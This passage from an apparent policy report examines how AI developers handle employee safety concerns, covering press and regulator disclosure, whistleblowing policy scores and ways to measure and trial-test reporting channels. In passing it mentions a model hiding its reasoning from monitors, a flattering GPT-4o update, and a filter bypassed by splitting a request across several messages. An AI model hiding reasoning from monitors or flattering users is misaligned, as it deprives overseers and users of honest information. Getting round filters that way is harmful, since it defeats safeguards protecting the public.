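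His colleagues recognised the argument, and one wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Researchers still at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then issued their own public warnings. Some staff formed groups, including the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as a side project to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition, encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

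Executives responded quickly. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay more than its substance, because Amodei already held many of these views. In July, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*, he had joined more than 1,100 AI company employees in signing a petition that asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

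A compliance officer can hardly investigate an objection that the chief executive has signed, and one company cannot fully address it alone. Executives feared that agreeing with rivals to slow down could breach competition law, and that Chinese developers might catch up in the meantime.

Both kinds of objection appeared in a November Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The number of sources shows that more than a few people hold this view, but not what share of staff do.

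The table separates the objections in the article by what might resolve them.

| Objection, in paraphrase | What might resolve it | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| This model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it | Evidence that other checks catch it, or a launch hold | The concern channel |
| The company should keep its most powerful models for internal use | A policy on which models to release | The chief executive and board |
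| The company should stop training new models | A change of strategy, probably with rivals and governments | The board, and governments |
| Executives will put profit ahead of safety | A check on the decisions that prompted the fear | The channel for a particular decision; otherwise the board |

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's point about internal models also applies to reporting channels. A channel limited to public releases would miss concerns about a model that thousands of employees already use, so it should also cover training and internal use.

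The person receiving a concern can ask the employee who raised it what would have to change for them to withdraw it. The channel can handle the concern if the answer is a test, a patch or a later launch date, but if the answer is a different strategy, the concern should go to the chief executive or the board. A manager could abuse this distinction by dismissing a precise complaint because the employee also wants AI development to slow down. The channel should therefore handle anything in the message that someone can check, whatever else the employee believes.

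Staff who object to the strategy also need a reply. A developer could promise that when 5% of employees sign a petition, the board will answer it in writing within 30 days. At a company with 3,000 staff, that would take 150 signatures, which is too many for one frustrated team to collect but easily achievable if the worry is widespread.

### What the cases can show

| Case and concern | What staff did inside, and the answer | Time until disclosure, and to whom | Company's public reply | What changed |
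|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023: false and dangerous answers | Message to colleagues, test feedback, risk evaluation; Gennai reportedly removed the advice to block the launch | About 2 months; press | Still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles | Bard stayed online |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24: harmful images, no warning to users | Reports, internal post, meeting with managers; no withdrawal | 2 weeks to LinkedIn, 2 months to lawmakers, 3 months to the FTC and press | It had recommended its internal channels | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
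| GPT-4o, 2024: one week of testing | Complaints; leaders kept the date and agreed a fallback | About 2 months after launch; press | It didn't cut corners | A promise of more time, then reports of less |
| OpenAI's models in testing, 2026: weak monitoring | Emails to executives, who cited the release date | Several months; press | It has internal channels and takes concerns seriously | More monitoring, after the attack |
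| Coxon, 2026: the pace of AI development | Discussion in staff group chats | Unclear; social media | Amodei called for slower development | Promises of embedded evaluators the same month |
| Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Internal debate, unresolved | Unclear; press | New safety requirements; Anthropic may slow down | Too early to tell |

In all four product cases, staff raised the concern internally first, which is good evidence that people who talk to journalists don't just skip the proper steps. But only Jones is known to have used an address meant for reporting AI problems. The Bard reviewers were doing their normal job, and the OpenAI employees complained to colleagues or wrote to executives. The cases are therefore better evidence of what happens to concerns raised in ordinary discussion than of whether formal channels work.

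None of the disclosures delayed a launch. Bard, Copilot Designer and GPT-4o were already public when the press reported the warnings, and the Times published the OpenAI emails after the attack. On this record, an employee who wants to stop a release has little reason to expect press coverage to stop it in time.

The series can't show how often internal reports succeed, because successes rarely become news. If a tester reports a weak filter and an engineer fixes it the next day, no journalist will hear about it. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI's researchers raised concerns became public because so many people were waiting for the model.

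Suppose one developer receives 200 concerns a year and handles 190 of them well, and one of the ten disappointed people calls a reporter. A second developer receives 20, handles all of them badly, and also ends up in one news story. Outsiders would see one failure at each company, although the first has a much better channel. The press also misses employees who give up without telling anyone.

### Whether to go to the press

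Publicity can work when persuasion has failed, as the rifle images show. It also reaches people who can demand answers, and it puts the company's answer on the record. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI's 2024 promise to allow more time for testing mattered more once journalists could compare it with what the company did in 2025.

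The main danger of going to the press is that a story can help an attacker. The tester can safely describe the filter's weakness inside the company ("it lets a request through if the user splits it over four or five messages"), but if a newspaper printed that description, attackers could use it until an engineer fixed the filter. The tester could safely tell a reporter only that a safeguard against cyberattacks had failed a test before launch, and the reporter would find that hard to check.

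Companies can reasonably object that disclosure could expose trade secrets, though this objection is weaker than they tend to suggest. A company is entitled to protect details of how it trains its models, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments and mostly have no bearing on whether a release is safe. But developers often treat test results and internal disagreements as confidential too, and those are usually what a worried employee wants to disclose. Staff can also reveal trade secrets by accident in group chats that include people from rival companies.

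Press accounts can also be unfair. The reporter may hear only from people who lost the argument, and the company may be unable to answer without revealing the same secrets. The Washington Post's story would have made OpenAI look much worse if a member of the testing team had not explained the fallback plan. Leaks may also lead executives to let fewer people see test results, leaving fewer people able to spot the next problem.

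Reporting to a regulator avoids most of these problems, because an employee can show officials a transcript that no newspaper should print. The law also protects reports to public authorities much better than disclosures to journalists. But regulators can be slow or lack the power to act. The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter but declined to comment further, and the changes to Copilot Designer came after the press coverage.

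Going to the press about a release seems justified when someone who could delay it has had a specific warning and enough time to act, and no public authority is likely to act soon enough. Even then, the employee should give the full evidence to the authority and only the conclusion to the reporter. Jones roughly followed this order, although his LinkedIn letter came only two weeks after he found the fault. The case for speaking publicly is stronger when an employee objects to the company's whole direction, because the argument usually doesn't require confidential evidence and the decision affects everyone.

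### When the story appears

A developer should treat the published claim as a new report and start the usual deadlines, because the danger may still exist. Somebody should also search the channel's records, executives' inboxes and the team's chats to find out whether anyone raised the concern earlier, and who answered. Developers often start by looking for the source, but any investigation of the leak should wait until the company has settled the safety question.

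The company's public reply should then give the dates on which it received the warning and acted on it. If true, a reply such as "An employee told us on 4 March, we repeated her test on 5 March, and we blocked the subject on 6 March" would reassure people who have just read that a warning was not acted on. "We have robust channels" would not. If the company can't truthfully give a dated account, it has reason to doubt its channel and should tell its board before the next launch.

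## Measuring whether the channel is used and trusted

A board needs regular figures on whether staff use and trust its concern channel, so that it doesn't first learn from a newspaper that the channel has failed. Anyone outside the company who has to judge the channel needs such figures too, but AI developers publish almost none.

### What developers have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute checks whether each developer regularly measures how its whistleblowing system performs. It looks for figures on the outcome and length of investigations, the number of reporters who appeal, stay anonymous or suffer retaliation, and reporters' satisfaction. In the Summer 2026 index, all nine developers scored 0. The Institute gives 0 whenever it finds no information, so some may collect these figures privately. Anthropic must at least have a count of reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy, because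 it updates its board on them every quarter.

The Institute also surveys the companies, but none of its 16 questions on whistleblowing covers how many reports they receive. It could ask, "How many concerns about AI safety did staff report last year, and how many led to a change?" Five of the nine companies returned the 2026 survey, and a refusal to answer that question would also be informative.

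METR has come closest to getting usage data. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reports asking Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about that report or the documents behind it, such as the published safety report on Claude Opus 4. AIWI later wrote that Anthropic had informally given METR information on how staff used the system, but AIWI gives no number.

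METR's question was good because it concerned the evidence for one conclusion, so METR would have known where to look if the answer had been "yes". A "no" would have been harder to interpret, because employees could criticise the evidence without anyone calling it whistleblowing. For example, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team had written its own review of the report, which METR also read. Outside reviewers should therefore also ask whether anyone objected informally or in writing.

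### What AI staff say

The main evidence on whether staff know and trust their reporting channels is still AIWI's interviews. Many of the insiders interviewed didn't know about or understand their company's system, but AIWI gives no sample size, so the findings can't be turned into a percentage or used to compare companies. AIWI's research also suggests that employees suspect a report would achieve nothing, or might even be a trap. One former insider said that managers were automatically told when somebody took training on the whistleblowing process. At a company like that, low attendance at the training might mean that staff were afraid of being noticed.

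The Future of Life Institute suggests a better survey in which at least 70% of staff should agree, anonymously, that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It cites no such survey for any of the nine developers. The standard is useful, but a company could meet it and still have a serious problem.

Suppose 40% of staff answer the survey and 80% of those who answer agree with the statement. If only half of the others would have agreed, agreement across the whole company is 62%. People who distrust their employer are probably less likely to fill in its survey, so the company should publish the response rate alongside the result.

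A company-wide average can also hide the answers of the people who matter most. Take a developer with 3,000 staff, of whom 100 test models for dangerous abilities. If 75% of the other 2,900 feel safe raising concerns but only 30% of the testers do, the average is 73.5% and the company passes. The survey should report results for testers, security staff and contractors separately, and an outside firm should hold the answers so that managers can't work out who gave them.

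It should also ask about more than fear, and keep awareness separate from trust, since staff can know how to report, as Boeing's did, and still expect to suffer for it. Four questions would cover most of what a developer needs to know:

- Could you find the reporting form today?
- Would you use it for a danger that breaks no rule?
- Would you expect an answer before the launch?
- Would you expect your career to suffer?

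### What the outside scores measure

AIWI sorts developers into levels by how much they publish. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a whistleblowing policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

All six developers that AIWI tracks have reached Level 0, and OpenAI reached Level 1 in 2024. Anthropic's publication in December 2025 moved it to Level 1 too, but only for its RSP policy, and AIWI's campaign page still lists it as below Level 1. AIWI lists no company at Level 2, but thinks Anthropic could be the first to reach it because it has already promised to monitor compliance with its policy. The levels measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 even if its published figures showed that it had fired many of the people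 who reported concerns.

AIWI has also assessed the content of OpenAI's policy. It made 13 recommendations on the 2024 version. In what it calls a preliminary review, it found that the 2026 version significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI can't take credit for all eight. One remaining gap is that the policy doesn't mention monitoring the reporting system or regularly reporting on it to the board, staff or public.

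The Future of Life Institute scores policies in five parts, each out of 10, and averages the scores. The table lists the four highest-scoring developers in 2026 and their overall Future of Life Institute scores from 2025.

| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
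| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Monitoring and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| **Overall, Summer 2026** | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| **Overall, July 2025** | 2.44 | 3.56 | 1.54 | 2.44 |

The scores are high for inviting reports and low for handling them. Meta's 2 for monitoring comes entirely from its staff training.

In July 2025 the Institute also scored ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, as a benchmark. The standard got 8.35, more than twice OpenAI's score. The Institute didn't score it on AI safety. On the four parts scored for both, OpenAI averaged about 3.4, so the gap is slightly larger when only those parts are compared.

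All four companies' scores rose a lot within a year, but the scores are too rough for small differences to matter. OpenAI got 10 for anonymous two-way reporting in July 2025 and 0 in 2026, although its Integrity Line still lets investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters. If the 0 is a mistake, correcting it would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. Anthropic's score for effectiveness metrics fell from 7 to 0 over the same period, even though the company had published its promise to monitor the policy in that time. The Institute may now expect results rather than promises.

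OpenAI also received the full 20 points for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time, but its deadlines apply only to Misconduct. They would not cover a tester who reports a broken filter.

A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. The Institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. Their main example was Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case didn't involve a model release, but it would probably matter more to an employee with doubts about one than Meta's score of 4.7.

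### What hotlines show in other industries

In recent years, the median in NAVEX's benchmarks has been about 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year. At that rate, a developer with 3,000 staff would receive 45 reports. If the shares in NAVEX's 2026 report held, about 25 would be anonymous, and investigators would confirm roughly 18 of the 45 at least in part. AI staff might report more because the stakes are higher, or less because they are used to arguing in chat channels.

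A low number of reports is not necessarily a good sign. In research published in 2020, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms to compare each firm's report volume with its later fines and lawsuits. Their main result, as quoted by AIWI, was that higher volume went with "fewer and lower amounts of government fines and material lawsuits".

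That doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because managers who encourage staff to speak up may also run the company better in other ways. Every firm in the data had a hotline, so the study compares firms with many reports and firms with few, and can't show what would happen without a hotline. A fine is also a poor proxy for a dangerous release, which may break no law. Still, the result gives a board good reason to ask questions when the number of reports falls.

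EQS Group, which sells hotlines, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. Of those that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered more than 80% of the loss. These are the companies' own estimates and include only the losses they knew about. The survey suggests that staff often notice wrongdoing that auditors miss, but it doesn't show how often they notice technical dangers.

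Some companies elsewhere publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 companies in the Netherlands did so, mostly in their annual reports. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples. But a yearly total can look healthy while one office loses the most important reports. At Microsoft, Shane Jones's reports about the company's image generator went for months without a tracking number.

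### Does reporting inside raise the risk of retaliation?

AIWI cites the 2021 report of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to people whose information leads to successful cases. In that report, three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their organisation. AIWI also states that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involve people who reported internally first. For cases under federal whistleblower laws generally, it gives "over 90%", citing research by Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, and others. AIWI concludes that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation.

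The two SEC figures don't establish how much riskier it is to go inside first than to go straight to the SEC. People who went inside first make up 95% of those punished, but the 75% figure is their share of award winners, and nobody has published their share of everyone who had a concern. Using 75% for that missing share would put their risk at about six times that of people who went straight to the SEC.

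An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 10,000 employees have a concern about securities fraud. Of these, 9,500 tell their company first and 500 go straight to the SEC. Employers punish 2% of each group, which is 190 people and 10 people, so 95% of those punished reported internally first. Awards go to 100 people, 75 who reported internally first and 25 who went straight to the SEC. The example matches both of the SEC's percentages, even though reporting internally was no more dangerous than going to the SEC.

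The answer depends almost entirely on the missing share:

| Share of all reporters who go inside first | Their risk of retaliation compared with people who go straight to the SEC |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times as high |
| 90% | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | The same |
| 98% | 0.4 times as high |

This can be worked out by dividing the odds of having reported internally first among people who suffered retaliation (95 to 5) by the same odds among all reporters.

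Reporting inside could still be riskier, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The retaliation cases also leave out some employees. Those who report only inside the company have no Dodd-Frank protection, so they may never appear in the SEC's figures, and those who reported a problem that the company quickly fixed won't appear either.

The figures support the advice to see a lawyer before reporting, but they don't show that an AI employee would be safer if she skipped the internal channel. No one has collected comparable data on AI companies. A developer could collect its own by tracking what happens to everyone who reports.

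### What it means when nobody reports

Of the 45 reports expected each year at a developer with 3,000 staff, most will be about colleagues, expenses and the like. If three are expected to concern a model release, and these arrive independently, the chance of a year with none is about 5% (e⁻³). A year without one would therefore be surprising, though a quarter without one would not. The table shows how the chance changes with the expected number of reports.

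| Expected reports about releases per year | Chance of none in a quarter | Chance of none in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 37% |
| 3 | 47% | 5% |
| 6 | 22% | 0.2% |

Reports about releases probably aren't independent, because one bad launch can prompt several. If the three expected reports usually concern the same launch, the developer should expect about one such launch a year, and the chance of a year with no reports rises to 37%. A small developer with 300 staff and the same rates would expect about one release report every three years, so it can learn even less from a year without one.

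A board that receives a quarterly update showing zero reports should therefore neither relax nor panic. It should ask which of these explanations fits:

| Why nobody reported | How to check |
|---|---|
| Nobody had a serious concern | Compare with staff surveys and outside testers' findings |
| Staff settled concerns in ordinary discussion | Search the chats and launch notes for a few recent releases |
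| Staff don't know about the channel | Ask a random sample to find the form |
| Staff expect no result, or fear the consequences | Anonymous survey run by an outside firm |
| The policy doesn't cover their concerns | Look for concerns sent to other channels, or turned away |
| Reports arrived but someone filed them elsewhere | Check the records of HR, security and the bug bounty programme |
| Staff went outside | Ask departing employees, and check press and regulators' inquiries |

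A channel can receive few reports for several reasons at once. Anthropic could receive few through its RSP channel because its researchers argue openly about risk, which is healthy, and also because the channel doesn't cover concerns about a weak filter against cyberattacks. Only the second reason would need fixing, and Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart from the number of reports alone.

### Figures to track and publish

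AIWI suggests that companies publish figures such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously, their outcomes, appeals, retaliation complaints, and how many reporters have since left. A developer also needs to know whether reports arrive and get answers in time to affect a release. The table includes both kinds of measure.

| What to measure | What it helps to show | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
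| Concerns about releases, by route, including informal questions | Whether staff use the channel or go round it | Board; public once a year |
| Share answered in writing before the launch | Whether the process is fast enough | Board; public once a year |
| Share that led to a new test, a patch or a launch hold | Whether reporting changes anything | Board; public once a year |
| Share of anonymous reports, and how many of their authors return | Trust, and how well investigators follow up | Board; public once a year |
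| Staff who can find the form and don't expect to suffer for using it | Awareness and trust | Public, with the response rate |
| Reporters who left or lost model access within a year, compared with similar colleagues | Possible retaliation | Board and an outside reviewer |
| Earlier warnings found after an incident | Concerns that the channel missed | Board; public summary |

Counting missed warnings is the best measure in the table, though few developers would enjoy doing it. After each serious incident, someone would search chats, emails and test notes for people who had foreseen the problem. The emails that two OpenAI employees sent to executives about weak monitoring would count as a missed warning unless somebody had logged them. If the channel received no reports in a year, the board would learn much more from a count of five missed warnings than from the lack of reports.

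The company should not set a target for the number of reports. If managers get credit for a low number, they will steer people towards raising concerns informally instead. A high target would fill the channel with trivial reports. A rise in the share of anonymous reports is hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff have become more afraid or that people who used to keep quiet have started to report.

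Comparing reporters with their colleagues requires several years of data. Suppose 15% of similar staff leave in a normal year, and two of the five people who reported a safety concern have left. Two or more departures would happen by chance about one time in six. An outside reviewer should read the two files, but the board shouldn't conclude from the numbers alone that managers forced them out.

Publishing small numbers can expose the people who reported. If a company announces that it received one safety report last year and confirmed it, the team concerned will probably know who made it. Developers could give ranges, such as "fewer than five", and publish well after the launch. They could also send their figures to an outside body that combines them. If ten developers each had three reports about releases, that body could publish the share answered before launch, which no developer could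 safely publish alone.

Someone independent should check the figures, because a company decides what counts as a report. The firm that reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its RSP procedures could compare a sample of logged reports with the original messages. It could then tell the board the actual time between a reporter's first message and the company's answer.

### Testing the channel with trial reports

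A developer can test whether its channel works before anyone has a real concern to report. The quickest test is to ask 30 randomly chosen staff and contractors to find the reporting form on their own phones within five minutes, which takes up to two and a half hours of staff time. If ten or more fail, the company should make the form easier to find before it does anything else.

A trial report tests what happens next. The board's safety committee or an outside reviewer could arrange six a year:

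1. **Choose a harmless fault.** Engineers can use one they have already fixed, or plant one in a copy of a model that no customer can reach. The report must not accuse a real person.
2. **Vary the route.** One report could arrive through the web form on a Saturday evening. Others could go to an executive by email, to a vendor's supervisor, or to an outside tester's usual contact.
3. **Appoint a coordinator.** This person knows about the trial and can end it before it delays a real launch or keeps engineers up all night.
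4. **Time each step.** The coordinator records when somebody confirms receipt, when an engineer tries to reproduce the fault, and when a decision reaches the reporter.
5. **Check confidentiality.** The coordinator finds out how many people learned the reporter's name and whether anyone tried to identify an anonymous one.
6. **Explain afterwards.** Everyone who handled the report hears that it was a trial, and the company fixes whatever failed without punishing the person who was on call.

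At least one trial should repeat the case of the weak filter that our tester found on a Thursday before a Tuesday launch. In another, two experienced testers should report that a model's tone seems wrong without being able to explain why, which is roughly what happened before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update. This second trial would show whether the people receiving reports ask for examples or close the case.

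Staff should know that trial reports are sometimes sent through the channel, because discovering a secret trial could make them doubt the whole channel. But the people who handle reports must treat every report as real until the coordinator tells them otherwise. If they don't, somebody under pressure to launch will decide that an awkward report is probably a trial.

A few successes are weak evidence that a channel works. A channel that passes 12 trials in a row, which would take two years at this rate, could still be failing up to about 22% of the time. A single failure is more useful because it usually reveals a specific fault, such as an unread inbox or a deputy nobody had told about the job.

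Test reports can't measure retaliation, because the people filing them have nothing at stake. A year after each real report, an outside interviewer should call the person who filed it, if they gave their name, and ask what happened to them and whether they would report again. The calls should include people who have since left.
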